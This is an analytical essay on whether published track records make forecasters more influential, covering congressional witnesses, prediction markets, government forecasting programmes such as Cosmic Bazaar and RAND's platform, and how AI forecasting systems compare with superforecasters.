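Journalists could give track records more influence by reporting them whenever they quote a forecaster. They might remember only famous misses, though, and one miss doesn't show how accurate a forecaster is overall. They would have to report the record of every source, including those they agree with, and it should appear in the story itself, since few readers would follow a link to it.

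### Asking witnesses for their forecasts

The US House of Representatives already requires witnesses from outside government to submit a curriculum vitae and disclose certain government funding. A committee could add a page of past forecasts to these documents with little effort. Witnesses would pick their successes if left to choose, so the committee's staff should select the forecasts, starting with any the witness has previously given legislators.

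Asking every witness the same ten questions about the coming year and publishing the answers would be better still. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast to the Senate lacked criteria for judging whether it came true. If he had been given a form with a box for those criteria, he or the committee's staff would have had to supply them.

Ten answers would not reveal much at first. Under the weighting rule and the earlier illustrative assumptions, ten independent questions should get a weight of 10 ÷ (10 + 25), or 0.29. If the answers have a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of questions falls to 3.6 and the weight to 0.13. The record would take several years of hearings to become useful, and many of the witnesses might no longer be testifying by then.

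Committee chairs are a bigger obstacle. A chair who invites witnesses because they support a bill has no reason to publicise their wrong forecasts. The proposal, which remains untested, is therefore more likely to succeed as a standing rule for all witnesses than if each chair decides.

### Making status and accuracy travel together

If audiences and officials listen to prestigious people anyway, one solution is to score those people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to do this with LEAP, its standing panel of AI experts. The institute's chief executive argues in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that ordinary forecasting platforms don't attract the experts policymakers rely on, so the platforms' results are hard to cite in government reports.

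According to the institute's chief executive, the International AI Safety Report and the *New York Times* have cited its research, and its tournament on existential risks helped inspire a large funder, Coefficient Giving, to seek proposals for better AI benchmarks. But LEAP has no overall score yet, so any influence it has had comes largely from its members' standing and the institute's methods. If scores add influence, people should quote the panel's most accurate members more once the scores are available. The institute is already working to identify "Top AI forecasters" from the panel.

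Prestigious people have good reason to avoid having their forecasts scored, because a Turing Award winner gains little standing from a good score and may lose a lot from a bad one. A panel can offer them anonymity, but then viewers can't connect the score to the person they see on television.

Institutions can also do the reverse and give posts to people with good records. RAND (2024) hired six of the top forecasters on its public platform to work with its analysts and teach them forecasting methods. An official who would ignore an anonymous username near the top of a leaderboard may listen to the same person as a RAND adjunct. This costs only a few salaries and gives the forecaster a credential based on measured accuracy. But forecasters would keep the title even if their accuracy declined, so the employer would have to keep scoring them.

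### Prediction markets in the news

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. A price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. These prices now reach large audiences. In December 2025 the news channels CNN and CNBC each agreed to use prices from the American market Kalshi in their coverage.

Prediction market prices attract attention without relying on anyone's credentials, and traders lose money when they are wrong. But a price doesn't show which individual forecaster to believe, and a viewer who sees "60%" on screen doesn't learn how often events at that price have happened. No known study tests whether seeing market prices makes audiences less impressed by famous forecasters.

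The prices are also least reliable where AI forecasts matter most. Suppose a contract pays $1 in seven years if AGI has arrived, the true chance is 50%, and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere. If the market pays no interest, a "yes" contract is worth only

0.50 ÷ 1.05⁷ ≈ $0.36

today, and so is a "no" contract. Well-informed traders will buy "yes" only below 36 cents, and "no" only when "yes" costs more than 64 cents. Any price in between can persist, because nobody gains by correcting it.

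The same problem affects the prices of unlikely events even within a year. If the true chance of an AI disaster is 1% and interest is 5%, a "no" contract that pays $1 in a year is worth 0.99 ÷ 1.05, or about 94 cents, today. The price of "yes" could therefore stay near 6 cents, about six times the true chance. Markets that pay interest reduce these errors, but the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute says traders also have an incentive to keep their reasons private.

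Public opposition is another risk. In 2003 DARPA, the US military's research agency, cancelled a planned market on geopolitical events after an outcry over people betting on national security. Employees of AI companies could cause a similar outcry by betting on results they had already seen, even if their bets made the prices more accurate.

### How government programmes fared

Governments have already run large tests of whether officials will use scored forecasts if they can get them.

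| Programme | Who took part | Evidence of accuracy | Use and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence community's prediction market, 2010–2020 | 4,300 people with access to a classified network | More accurate than intelligence reports in one disputed study | An estimated 10–20 citations in finished reports; funding expired |
| IARPA's tournament, 2010–2015 | Volunteers in university-based teams | The Good Judgment Project beat the classified market | No known citations in finished reports |
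| Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, from 2020 | 2,000 forecasters by 2023, from 41 departments and several allies | Apparently none published | Reportedly closed |
| RAND's platform and its predecessors | 3,433 forecasters | 50 selected forecasters beat the crowd in 2024 | Used in RAND's research; closed |

The American market collected about 190,000 forecasts. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the market with 99 forecasts in 41 intelligence reports and found that the market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth. For an event that happened, for example, the market's probability might have been 70% and a report's implied probability 59%.

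The reports weren't written as numerical forecasts, so the comparison depended on how readers translated them into numbers. Mandel also points out in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) that analysts are held far more accountable for their reports than traders are for their trades. That pressure may explain why strategic forecasts on the most important subjects have tended to be underconfident. The traders may therefore have had less of an advantage in insight than the gap suggests.

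Even so, it was accurate enough to deserve more attention than it got. The estimate of 10–20 citations, which comes from one official, works out at no more than one for every 9,500 forecasts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, asked 25 national security professionals how such a programme could become permanent, and inferred from their answers what had gone wrong:

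- 60% pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts who had nothing to gain by citing the market.
- 56% pointed to decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities.
- 48% said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were.
- 8% mentioned difficulty of use, and 8% mentioned methods that people couldn't see into.

Publicising the market's accuracy would have addressed only the third problem. One former analyst had assumed the people forecasting on it were bored colleagues "who did not have an actual job". But others knew the market was accurate and still saw no use for it. One argued that most big foreign policy decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%.

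No office was responsible for putting the forecasts into reports, either. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA, which decided that running a finished product was outside its role as a research agency. Funding ran out in 2020. Many interviewees thought a single senior "champion" could have changed this by asking to see the crowd's forecast, which would have given analysts a reason to supply it.

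The researchers knew most of the interviewees through earlier forecasting work, so these views may not be typical. Ciocca and colleagues probably drew on the same interviews, since the two papers share an author and some quotations. The agreement between the papers is therefore not independent confirmation.

Cosmic Bazaar was more popular with officials. About 1,300 people joined in its first year, though only some 200 forecast regularly each month, according to *The Economist*'s *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Participants worked from public information on 30 to 40 questions at a time. In 2023 the programme began putting the same questions, including some on AI, to its own forecasters and to those on the American platform INFER (INFER, 2023). RAND later took over INFER. Ciocca and colleagues praise Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model, but they cite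 evidence of participation and give no accuracy figures.

The executive director of the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, writes in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that Britain has since closed its internal forecasting market (probably Cosmic Bazaar). The director previously worked at the Treasury and met ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. The director argues that a senior official would probably send back a raw percentage in a minister's briefing as too technical. The Swift Centre competes for funding with the platforms the essay criticises, but the description of ministers fits what the American interviewees said about decision-makers.

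RAND has kept a public archive of its platform, with 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions. Its 2024 review lists projects that used the forecasts, including one that compared the crowd's and RAND analysts' views of China's chipmaking equipment. The review describes how the results would inform policy proposals but doesn't name any decision they changed.

Some influence may be secret. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says its work has informed AI companies' safety policies and it has advised senior US security officials, but most of the details are confidential. Outsiders can't check those claims, or tell whether the forecasts changed a decision or supported one already made.

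Recent proposals would fit forecasts into work officials already do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends putting forecasts in regular intelligence briefings, letting policymakers request questions, and reviewing afterwards how the forecasts affected decisions. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) also presents forecasting as an addition to analysts' existing methods. These ideas address the failures the interviewees described, but they are still only recommendations. The reviews would be especially valuable because the earlier programmes left so little evidence of their effects.

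### Forecasting systems have records but no credentials

AI forecasting systems are an unusual test of whether a track record is enough to make people trust a forecaster. They have no degrees or prizes, and by late 2026 the best were about as accurate as top human forecasters on ordinary questions.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a score of 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for forecasting 50% every time. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened would score 68.9 and have a Brier score of 0.097 (0.311²). Similarly, a score of 62.8 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.138. The institute announced the result in July under the title *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on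 ForecastBench*.

The two groups didn't answer the same questions. The superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data helps a lot. It also quotes a forecaster's point that if enough systems take the test every two weeks, one will eventually pass by luck. In *Not So Fast*, the company complains that nobody has ruled out systems copying market prices. These objections are reasonable, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in raising them because it sells superforecasters' forecasts.

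Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions. Its professionals beat a team of the best systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* puts the lead at 1.25 points in spring 2026, and it fell to 0.26 by the summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). That doesn't prove they are equal, because these estimates can be imprecise. The spring results were compatible with anything from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the systems.

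AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August 2026, with the summer contest still running, they held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with one of the companies that build such systems, calls these "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

The AI systems place high partly because they keep answering questions after many people stop. In the spring contest, one of Metaculus's own systems ranked 33rd against 1,130 people. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows that it also ranked 33rd against just the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

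Track records are weakest on questions about AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the top human forecasters and forecasting systems gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. If the September solution holds up, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.90. A system that matches superforecasters on elections may not be able to predict when AGI will arrive.

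Experiments on simpler algorithms give mixed evidence about whether people will accept a forecast from an AI system. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm do better. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals in the same research gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which hurt their accuracy.

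Ordinary readers may therefore accept these systems sooner than officials do. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that a perfect four-question record made an AI assistant very persuasive, though their assistants could argue with people. None of these studies tested today's forecasting systems with their real records.

An AI forecaster can build a long record quickly because it can answer hundreds of questions in a season. But the record belongs to a particular version, so when a developer replaces the underlying model, audiences have to decide how much of the old score still applies. They also need to know who controls the system, since an AI company has a stake in forecasts about AI regulation.

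### Reasons, policy choices and responsibility

Critics of forecasting correctly point out that officials need reasons, advice about what would happen under different policies, and a person who will answer for the result. A score supplies none of these, so a minister needs more than a number from the best forecaster. But officials still have to decide whose reasons to believe, and scores can help them do that.

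The easiest thing to add to a track record is the reasoning behind the forecasts. RAND's forecasters wrote 183,752 rationales, about nine for every ten forecasts, and a briefing could summarise the best ones on each side. The interviewees also wanted to know who had taken part and what evidence they had used. The track record helps readers judge the rationales, because a fluent argument is easy to produce, especially for a language model, and a good score is some evidence that the person or system behind it usually reasons well.

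Policy advice is harder. It needs conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an outcome *if* a government does something. These can mislead even when they are perfectly accurate. Suppose that half of all years are dangerous and half are calm, and that Congress requires safety tests for AI in 80% of dangerous years and 20% of calm ones. The tests halve the chance of a serious accident, from 60% to 30% in a dangerous year and from 20% to 10% in a calm one. A perfect forecaster who doesn't know which kind of year is coming would say:

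P(accident, if Congress requires tests) = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

P(accident, if it doesn't) = 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

The tests halve the risk, but an official who compared 26% with 28% would conclude that they hardly matter. The two figures are close because Congress mostly acts when danger is already high. Asking only about dangerous years would show the true effect, a risk of 30% with the tests and 60% without them. Alexander suggests that AI systems could solve this problem by forecasting every combination of many conditions, which would be too much work for a human panel.

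It is not yet clear that AI forecasters can answer conditional questions well, such as what would happen under each of two policies. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested systems on conditional questions about a year before Alexander wrote, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. These forecasts are also hard to score, because only one policy happens and nobody sees the result of the other. The institute is therefore testing systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows. A good score there would be encouraging, but politics is much more complex than the game.

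Responsibility has to stay with a named official, so one workable rule would let analysts reject the crowd's forecast if they explain why. In interviews by Samotin and colleagues, 60% supported requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the rule as a formality. It might work better if analysts wrote down their own probability before seeing the crowd's, because that would expose real disagreements and give each analyst a forecasting record.

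Exposing disagreement may help a minister more than a small gain in accuracy would. The Swift Centre's director thinks forecasting is most useful when two people in the same room discover that their probabilities are 40 points apart. They then have to find out why, and they would miss that conversation if a system gave them the answer.

Analysts may resist having their forecasts scored. One interviewee expected mid-level officials to be "very apprehensive" about a system that recorded their errors. An agency could reassure them by keeping individual scores private and using them only for training. But a minister choosing between two analysts would then be unable to see their scores and would still have to rely on their job titles.
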